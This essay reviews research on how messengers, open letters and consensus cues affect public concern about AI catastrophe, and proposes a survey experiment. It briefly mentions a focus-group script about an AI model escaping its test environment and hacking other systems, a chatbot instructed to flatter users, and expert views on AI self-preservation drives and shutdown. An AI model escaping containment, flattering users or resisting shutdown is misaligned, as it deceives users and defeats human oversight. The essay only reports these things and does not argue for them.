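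All the Observatory's participants came from Prolific. Peter Wildeford, another commenter on Otto's summary, warned that the site's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited on Prolific but balanced their samples by ideology and gender.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same before-and-after method at a public talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the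 survey both before and after.

The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but these figures are the midpoints of answer ranges (40–60% and 60–80%), and a median near the edge of a range can jump 20 points when only a few people change their answers. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

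If people had only been answering carelessly, about as many would have lowered their answers as raised them, so something about the evening shifted their answers. Without a control group, we can't tell whether it was the arguments, Soares's authority, the mood of the room or a feeling that a higher answer was now expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this last possibility, which anonymous voting reduces but does not remove. They also acknowledge that people who choose to attend a talk with such a title are unusual. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second.

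The average estimate rose most, by 12 points, among people who said they had previously heard a little about the subject. It rose by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal and fell by 4 among the ten who called themselves experts, because two of them lowered their estimates. All these groups started with similar estimates, so the well-informed did not simply have less room to raise theirs.

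The elaboration likelihood model predicts this if people who know little rely on the speaker's standing, but one would also expect it if newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time. Respondents also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they hadn't known much before.

### Why a credible message and a worried reader go together

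In the Oxford experiment, readers who found an article more credible also tended to see more risk. The student treated fear and credibility as two ways an article could affect concern. On this account, the frightening article raised perceived risk by scaring readers, but the increase was smaller than it would have been because they found it less credible than the other articles.

Researchers call this a mediation analysis. It estimates how much of a message's effect passes through credibility by multiplying two numbers:

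effect through credibility = a × b

Here *a* is the article's effect on how credible people find it, and *b* is the rise in concern that comes with each extra point of credibility among people who read the same article. Random assignment makes the estimate of *a* trustworthy but doesn't help with *b*, because chance decided which article people read, while readers chose their own credibility ratings.

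A hypothetical example shows how misleading b can be. Suppose 100 people read a warning that changes nobody's mind. Fifty of them were already worried about AI, and 40 of those find the warning credible. Of the 50 who were not worried, only 15 find it credible. Of the 55 people who find the warning credible, 40 (73%) are therefore worried, compared with 10 (22%) of the 45 who don't. Credibility and concern are strongly associated even though the warning had no effect, because people who were already worried were more likely to find it credible.

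Persuasion can also increase perceived credibility. A reader who finds an argument convincing may decide that the writer must know the subject, as the students in Petty and colleagues' study did after hearing strong arguments. In either case, making a message look more credible, such as by adding a professor's name, might change attitudes much less than the correlation suggests.

Asking people about their worry beforehand and adjusting for it would solve part of the problem, but the argument itself could still raise both ratings. Measuring trust in advance, as Hovland and Weiss did, helps with that. However, they could attribute the difference to the source only because they also randomly assigned which source each student saw. The Observatory's finding about trusted outlets lacks this random assignment. Each outlet came with its own story, so the more trusted outlets could easily have had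 better stories.

An article's credibility is also different from a person's. The Oxford student asked about the credibility of the message, and readers can find an article credible because it is calm and detailed, without knowing or caring who wrote it.

### Whether famous warnings have mobilised the public

A warning may change survey answers for a few minutes without leading anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three years of prominent warnings from authority figures have not produced sustained public engagement. They cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. The British government's AI safety summit that November barely registered in the search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025,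 when news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The Oxford experiment gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. Readers of the frightening article were slightly more inclined than the control group to look for information about AI risks and to talk about them, which is not how people avoiding a subject behave. But these were only intentions, stated minutes after reading.

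The Observatory's surveys suggest at least some lasting awareness. When Americans were asked to list likely causes of human extinction, before being shown anything, about 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a later figure of 24% in a sample of 300. These results don't contradict Trippenbach and colleagues, who are interested in whether people act. ChatGPT became famous over the same period, so the rise doesn't show that the experts' warnings worked. No comparable country went without the warnings, so neither the searches nor the surveys can show what difference they made.

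Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages. They picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

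This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate everything highly. The scores show how much more compelling people found one message than another, but not how many of the six themes, if any, would move people to act. They also reflect only what respondents said would move them.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a trial in which the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms. Extinction scored 14 out of 100 on the group's index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harms. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

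Both results concern the subject of a message and reveal little about the effect of the messenger. Neither test attributed the same sentence to a scientist and to someone else, so a low score for extinction does not mean that people ignore scientists. Trippenbach and colleagues did vary their tactics within each theme. For jobs and children, messages that stated a concrete risk did better than messages that appealed to consensus or to what other people think. This may mean that a tangible harm matters more to people than the number of supporters, but each tactic had its own wording, so the sentences may just have differed in quality. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when an expert talks about a subject that people already care about. Hinton warns about job losses as well as extinction, and his name might help one of those messages more than the other.

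## Experiments that change only the named source

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a scientist, a Nobel laureate or a company head gives the same warning of AI catastrophe. The nearest attempts changed the text along with the messenger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants rated a script as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and the script became much more persuasive. Engagious also changed other passages and did not randomly assign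 people to the scripts, so the comparison can't show what effect the three names had.

A reading packet used in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has the same problem because it pairs an article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google with an overview of catastrophic AI risks. Experiments on other subjects, including one on a different harm from AI, better isolate the effect of the source.

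### A scientist or a news article

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans to test messages about AI's effect on the environment. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Four groups each read one paragraph, and a control group read nothing. The negative paragraph said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The positive one said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050.

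Each paragraph had two versions. One version of the negative paragraph credited the figures to "an analysis recently published by a scientist" and the other to "a recent news article". The only other difference was whether the text linked to the journal or the news story.

The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's, on scales from −100 to 100.

| Belief or policy (control average) | Positive, scientist | Positive, news | Negative, scientist | Negative, news |
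|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment (8.5) | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity (32.8) | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies (41.7) | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling (6.7) | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |

On the environment, the choice between the positive and negative paragraphs made a difference of about 50 points. Crediting a scientist instead of a news article made both paragraphs slightly less persuasive, by 0.3 points for the positive one and 2.1 for the negative one.

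Brodeur and colleagues don't report the uncertainty of these two gaps, but the standard errors they give for each group allow an approximation, because the groups are almost equal in size. Subtracting the news article's score from the scientist's gives a 95% interval of about −7 to +7 points for the positive paragraph and −5 to +10 for the negative one. Averaged over both paragraphs, the scientist moved readers about 1 point less in the intended direction than the news article did, with an interval from 6 points less to 4 points more. The news versions moved readers by about 25 points on average, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for scientists but not a modest one.

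Only the scientist's warning significantly raised support for stricter rules, but its effect was just 4.3 points larger than the news article's, with an interval from about −2 to +11, so the study does not establish that scientists are better at winning support for regulation. The only significant difference between messengers was that, after the positive paragraph, readers of the scientist's version leaned 9 points further towards an AI-enabled fridge. With 14 outcomes and two paragraphs, the study has 28 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

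Participants trusted scientists more than the news media before reading anything. The control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and its trust in the news media at 47, and the other groups gave similar ratings. The source was also hard to overlook, because participants were asked to identify it right after the paragraph and before the questions on AI. However, they may have assumed that a news article full of precise figures was reporting research, in which case both groups thought they were hearing from scientists, one of them secondhand.

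The experiment also had no version without a named source, so both labels might have helped equally. Brodeur and colleagues planned to check whether the effects depended on people's prior trust in scientists, but left this for later work. They cite an earlier experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues, who varied the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness and likewise found an effect of the wording but not of the messenger.

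### A human expert, an AI model or no author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, did include a version with no named author. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one randomly assigned group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and showed a third no author.

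Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label). The human label produced 1.04 points more change than the AI label, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 2.89. The change with the AI label differed from the change with no label by only 0.11 points.

The most useful comparison for studying expert cues is between the human expert label and no named author. Adding the two differences gives the expert label an advantage of about 1.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.7 to 3.0. The label may therefore have added nothing, or as much as a third of the message's average effect.

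Two results hint at a small effect. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe their label, the human expert's lead over the AI model grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. This exclusion weakens the random assignment, because people who doubt a human label may differ from those who doubt an AI label. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. Party, education, prior knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no significant difference.

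Even the unsigned version appealed to experts. In their 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues explain that they had GPT-4o use evidence and expert endorsement to make the messages persuasive. The label therefore only added one more expert.

### Chatbots presented as people

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested a conversation instead of a fixed text. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then exchanged messages with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that it was an expert. They also varied whether the chatbot sounded human.

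Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone had a significant effect. Boissin and colleagues calculated that the data favoured a model without label or tone over one with both by a factor of about 518,000. The evidence against an effect of the label alone is weaker than that, because the simpler model also leaves out the tone and every interaction between label, tone and type of belief.

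The label was also less convincing than the one in the policy experiment. The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

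*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found a clear difference. Its 554 participants had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person, compared with 7 among those who knew they were talking to an AI. The adjusted gap was 5.88 points (interval 2.58 to 9.17). The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, not a medical expert.

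Ballot and colleagues tried to make the deception believable by giving each character a backstory, delaying the replies, adding spelling mistakes and running the study only during office hours. They still had to exclude 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of the otherwise eligible participants in that group. People who see through a trick may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the average drop in the human group would have been about 9 points, not far above the AI group's 7.

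Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and people who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised them. The Oxford experiment has the same problem.

### Why a label might do so little

One possible reason is that readers respond mainly to the argument. A reader who has just seen the figures on electricity use can judge them without caring much who supplied them. Labels seem to matter more for content that makes no argument. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the posts implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports a similar reaction to headlines, even true ones. However, these labels do more than identify a source,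 since someone who learns that a photograph is artificial also learns that it isn't evidence.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for the loss.

Another possibility is that readers assume an unsigned text has a competent author, so naming an expert tells them nothing new. Only a source they think ignorant or dishonest would then make a difference. Hovland and Weiss explained their result this way. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* fits this explanation, since a chatbot arguing for the consensus among economists persuaded people less when they thought it politically biased. In the policy experiment, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the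 message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Their answers don't show how competent they thought the author was.

The label may also be too weak. A few words such as "a policy expert" give readers no face, reputation or record, and people can believe the label without caring about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. A warning about the chatbot's flattery changed what people thought of it but did not reduce its effect on them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels likewise changed how much people trusted online comments, but a trust rating does not show whether a comment changed anyone's mind.

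A single experiment could tell these explanations apart by adding a bare claim without an argument, an unqualified author and a more vivid label.

| Explanation | Expert's name on a bare claim | Unqualified author of a full argument | More vivid expert label on a full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument does the work | Helps | As persuasive as no name | Little change |
| Readers assume a competent author | Adds little | Less persuasive than no name | Little change |
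| The label is weak | Adds little | As persuasive as no name | Starts to help |

More than one explanation may be true. Ballot and colleagues' study, which used an elaborate deception, suggests that a strong label can matter even alongside a full argument. But it also differed from Boissin and colleagues' study in topic and date, and people may have become warier of chatbots between the two.

### From energy use to extinction

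These experiments suggest that attributing a warning of AI catastrophe to "a scientist" would add little if the warning already contains good arguments and figures. They are weaker evidence about how a famous person's name would affect a one-sentence warning.

Under the elaboration likelihood model, the source should matter more when readers can't check a claim themselves. Nobody can look up whether AI will cause human extinction, for example, whereas readers can compare AI's electricity use with Ireland's. Extinction warnings also often reach the public as short claims, like the one in YouGov's question about the pause letter, so readers have little argument to consider besides the source's name.

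Real messengers also have motives and histories. Readers don't hold grudges against an unnamed policy expert or suspect him of promoting a product, but many have opinions about Altman. Naming him could make a warning less persuasive than leaving it unsigned, but none of these experiments tested this. Comparisons between an AI and a human provide little evidence about it either, because people who prefer to hear from a human may still disagree about which humans to believe.

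There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. Some people already know of Hinton's warnings, and the warnings themselves move people less than the messages in these experiments did. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings by at most about 7% of the scale. If a scientist's name made such a message a tenth more effective, the gain would be less than 1% of the scale, too small for any experiment described here to detect.

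Survey experiments also can't measure how a name affects whether people read a text, because every participant has to read it. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the psychologist Zakary Tormala found that people were more willing to hear opposing views from an AI than from a human. He measured openness to a message, not persuasion by it. Hinton's name might similarly get a warning onto the front page and lead people to read it without making the argument more convincing.

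### The missing experiment

Researchers could test how the named source of a warning about AI catastrophe affects people's responses without deceiving anyone. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, so a survey can truthfully attribute the same words to any of them. Five attributions would cover the main questions.

| Who the survey says endorses the statement | What the group would show |
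|---|---|
| Nobody | The effect of the words alone |
| A member of the public who agrees with it | Whether readers assume that an unsigned warning has a competent author |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | What an AI scientist's name adds |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist and Nobel laureate | What the prize adds |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Whether a company head helps or hurts |

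Half of each group would read only the statement. The other half would also read the same unattributed paragraph of reasons. A control group that reads a neutral text would bring the total to eleven groups. Describing the same man with and without his prize keeps his reputation, nationality and record constant, but readers who already know about the prize would reduce the measured difference.

Participants would rate their concern about AI catastrophe from 0 to 100, which would be the main outcome. They would then estimate the probability of catastrophe, rate their support for a specific policy, and be offered a real petition to sign. A few days earlier, an apparently unrelated survey would measure their concern and their trust in scientists and company heads, as Hovland and Weiss did with their students. The main survey would end with questions about who endorsed the statement and how expert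 and honest that person seemed. A follow-up four weeks later would test whether any effect of the name lasts.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups at the usual threshold, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers after allowing for each person's earlier answer. The intervals that Gallegos and colleagues report imply a σ of about 16 points for policy support. If answers about concern vary as much, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 1,000 people per group, or 11,000 in all. That is roughly the combined size of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments.

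Four comparisons matter most: Hinton without mention of his prize against no name, Altman against no name, Hinton against Altman, and Hinton with mention of his prize against Hinton without it. Each can combine the people who read the reasons with those who did not, which gives 2,000 people per attribution. With a stricter threshold to allow for four tests, the experiment could detect a difference of about 1.7 points, or 2 points in the follow-up if 30% of participants dropped out. An estimate near zero would make a true effect of more than about a point in either direction unlikely.

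With 1,000 people per group, the experiment could also detect a difference of about 2.8 points between a name's effect on the bare statement and its effect on the full argument. A gap between the effects of Hinton's and Altman's names might be due more to those two men than to differences between scientists and company heads in general. Repeating the experiment with Bengio and Amodei would help show whether the pattern extends beyond the first pair.

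## Open letters and claims of scientific consensus

Readers of an open letter may respond to the fame of the signatories, their number, the warning itself, or none of these. In April 2023, YouGov ran what appears to be the only split-sample test of an AI letter, using three wordings of its question about a six-month pause. Its first poll had cited only the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and after some feedback YouGov wanted to know whether this had influenced the answers.

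The table shows that test alongside two other surveys from the same month. The result in the last row comes from *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities.

| Survey | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders and their fears | 69% | 13% | 18% |
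| YouGov, 7–11 April | No letter | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The leaders, their fears and their critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | "Some" technology leaders, and others who disagreed | 51% | 25% | 24% |

### What YouGov's test can rule out

Only the survey of 7 to 11 April assigned wordings at random. In it, support was four points higher among people who read about the letter than among those who got the bare question, and opposition was three points lower. YouGov concluded that the wording "seems to have little effect here". With about 333 people in each group, the standard error is 3.8 points, which leaves a wide range of possible effects:

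95% interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 3.8 ≈ −3.5 to +11.5 points

The test makes a gain of fifteen or twenty points very unlikely, so "little effect" is fair if it means that the letter did not change opinion greatly, but the test does not show that the letter had no effect.

If the true effect was four points, a survey of this size had only about an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, each group would need about

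n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.61 × 0.39)/0.04² ≈ 2,400

people, or 7,200 for all three wordings. With 1,150 per group, a measured difference of four points would just count as significant, but luck pushes the measured difference below the true one as often as above it, so a survey of that size would miss a true four-point effect about half the time.

The letter wording also mentions both the thousand leaders and "profound risks", so any effect might have come from the phrase about risks rather than from the leaders. However, YouGov had asked everyone how likely AI was to end the human race before asking about the pause. Even people who got the question without the letter wording had just been thinking about the danger, so the phrase about risks probably had less effect.

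Adding the critics' reply lowered support by one point, with an interval from about −8 to +6. This test is too small to show whether the reply cancelled much of the increase in support from the letter.

### Why differences between polls are not effects

YouGov's second poll showed an eight-point drop from the first on an identically worded question. The interval for this drop runs from about 3 to 13 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Someone who compared the first poll with the bare question in the second would wrongly attribute the whole twelve-point difference to the letter.

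Elsey and Moss's 51% is easy to misread in the same way. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed rather than giving a figure like 1,000, which they thought might hint at the answer the pollster wanted, and they briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". This more neutral framing may explain the lower support, as they suggest, but they also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose and which YouGov's question lacked. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in their poll, compared with 75% under YouGov's wording with critics, so the neutral option explains only part of the gap. They recruited on Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate what all American adults would say.

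YouGov's randomised comparison gives a little reason to doubt that merely mentioning critics lowers support by many points. But YouGov did not say who the critics were, whereas Elsey and Moss told people that technology leaders themselves disagreed. Experts who disagree with each other may be much less persuasive than united experts who have outside critics. A survey could test this by randomly assigning respondents to one of the two descriptions of the opposition.

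In the same poll, Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. They estimated 70% support. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question three months earlier, in January, and found 55%. Opinion may have changed between the polls, or the two methods may have reached different kinds of people.

The same caution applies when two polls agree. In both YouGov polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, although only people in the first had just read about the letter. The matching figures suggest that the letter did not make people more worried, but other changes between the polls could easily have hidden an effect of a few points. YouGov had added questions about other causes of extinction, and it did not ask the 10% who thought extinction by AI impossible how concerned they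 were.

### Agreement with the statement on extinction

On 2 and 3 June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, Elsey and Moss showed it to 2,407 Americans. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), they estimate that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. They do not mention showing respondents the signatories' names. The 59% therefore measures agreement with the statement's wording, though some respondents must have seen the names in the news that week.

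Agreement also depends heavily on whom pollsters ask. Kestin and Soares report that after their Harvard event, 96% of respondents agreed that AI risk should be a global priority. They compare this with 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates.

Elsey and Moss had asked people in April how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, and asked again in June. The share who worried at most a little fell from 71% to 68%. Counting ties as half, there was a 52% chance that a random adult in June was more worried than a random adult in April, where 50% would mean no difference. The statement and its publicity came between the two polls, so they probably did not cause a sharp, widespread rise in everyday worry. They may have caused a small rise, or a larger one that faded within days or was offset by other news.

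Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one comment could fall into several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
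| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Distrust of the signatories is not among the reasons people gave for disagreeing. That does not show that people trusted the signatories, because people rarely comment on names they have not seen. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know why they disagree and may invent reasons afterwards.

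The reasons suggest that an expert's name could help with some objections. Someone might defer to Hinton on whether AI can cause extinction, how soon, and whether people could control it. One respondent dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis", a complaint that a scientist's name directly addresses. But the most common objection concerned how AI compares with other threats. Many people objected to ranking it with nuclear war and pandemics, and others thought climate change more urgent. An AI researcher's expertise does not extend to how dangerous those other threats are, so a reader could accept everything Hinton says about AI and still disagree with the statement.

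These polls describe opinion in the months after ChatGPT became famous, and no later split-sample poll appears to have repeated YouGov's test. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette told every respondent to its survey that advanced AI was controversial, that proponents cited benefits and critics warned of risks, and that "many AI researchers" expected a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI. Since nobody answered without these cues, the survey can't measure their effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. That proposal goes much further than a six-month pause on some systems, so the figure does not show whether support has risen since 2023.

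### Signatures and shares

"More than 1,000 technology leaders" is a consensus cue, a statement of how many experts, or what share of them, hold a view. Readers can't infer the share from the number alone, because a thousand signatures could come from nearly everyone in a small field or from a tiny minority of a large one.

Suppose a field has 50,000 researchers. A letter about a worry has 40,000 potential signers if 80% of them share it, and 2,500 if only 5% do. A well-run campaign could collect a thousand signatures from either group. A thousand signatures are therefore almost equally likely whether 5% or 80% of researchers are worried (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), so the number should barely change a careful reader's estimate of what most researchers think. It does show that more than a few eccentrics share the worry, which may be new information to someone who knows it only from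 films.

Reporting what share of scientists in a field agree requires a list of who belongs to the field and a survey of a fair sample of them. Readers told that "97% of climate scientists agree" also learn what share disagree. Psychologists have tested consensus percentages far more often than open letters.

### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model describes how learning about a scientific consensus might change opinion. In this model, people who hear that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. This estimate is the "gateway" belief. Raising it makes people more inclined to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and to worry about it, which in turn increases their support for public action.

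The model applies only when people misjudge how much scientists agree. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, put agreement in the research literature at 97% to 99.9%. The public's average estimates in six European countries ranged from 65% in Britain to 71% in Ireland, so a message about the consensus was new information to most people.

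*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading a consensus message once raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but raised their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. In the terms Elsey and Moss used for worry, a random reader of the message has about a 65% chance of giving a higher estimate of agreement than a random person who did not read it, but only a 53% chance of believing the facts more strongly.

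Većkalov and colleagues found the same pattern among 10,527 people in 27 countries, most of them university graduates. The 97% message raised estimates of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10 and worry by 0.05, though the interval for worry just includes zero. It had no direct effect on support for action. Adding that 88% of the climate experts surveyed called climate change a crisis had no additional effect.

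The messages worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists. These people had started with lower estimates of agreement among scientists and so had more to correct. People can learn that scientists agree without trusting them, though they presumably need that trust to adopt the scientists' opinion.

Consensus effects are small enough that YouGov's test could have missed them. If support for a pause depends on an underlying attitude that follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.12 standard deviations would raise support from 57% to about 62%. The four-point difference YouGov found for the letter is close to that. This may well be a coincidence, since the letter gave a count of leaders rather than a percentage of scientists, but YouGov's result is compatible with a consensus effect of the usual size.

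### Whether the gateway leads anywhere

Critics of the model accept that messages change estimates of agreement but doubt the later steps. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the 2015 experiment behind the model and found that people who read the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. In his view, a badly specified statistical model had concealed this.

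Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, who originated the model, argued in a reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, that the message did directly influence key beliefs. They had predicted that it would affect support for action only indirectly, through those beliefs. They also reported a large replication.

Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a chain of modest effects produces a tiny one at the end. As an illustration, suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support for action by 0.3. Then

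effect on support = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations

Directly detecting an effect this small would take about 17,000 people per group. Većkalov and colleagues had around 3,500, so their failure to find a direct effect on support does not refute the model. But such a small effect would matter little to anyone hoping to change policy with a single message.

Calculating the effect from the separate links also has the same weakness as estimating how much an article's credibility raises concern. Researchers randomly assign the message but not how much agreement people perceive, and someone who already believes in climate change may assume that scientists do too.

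*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pools nine studies with 12,975 people and finds that the model's whole chain fits the data, including the last step to support for public action. The pooled sample addresses the complaint that single studies were too small. But good fit does not establish the direction of causation. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, consensus messages about vaccination raised perceived agreement by about 10 percentage points, but, as the title indicates, the researchers could not show that this increased support for vaccination.

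The best evidence for the second step is the randomised effect of 0.12 on personal belief, which doesn't depend on the correlations. The effects for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested messages on both topics with psychology students and again found that the messages changed agreement with the scientists by changing perceived consensus. The scientists' message on genetically modified food is that it is safe, so a consensus cue can reassure people as well as alarm them.

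The one application of the model to AI also uses a positive message. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages indirectly raised support for AI research. People perceived more agreement among scientists, which made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI. This suggests that the model can work for AI, but whether perceived agreement can also increase worry about catastrophe remains untested.

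### When the experts disagree

A climate message can truthfully report that scientists almost all agree, but what a message about AI catastrophe can truthfully report depends on what AI experts think. Field surveyed 111 of them in 2025, including academics, engineers and safety researchers. The table shows how many agreed with each of five statements before reading anything, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

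| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
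| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Of the experts surveyed, 77% think AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% think such risks are overstated. Since these figures add up to more than 100%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still work on it. But campaigners on either side could truthfully quote only the figure that suits them, and their readers would get very different impressions of the field.

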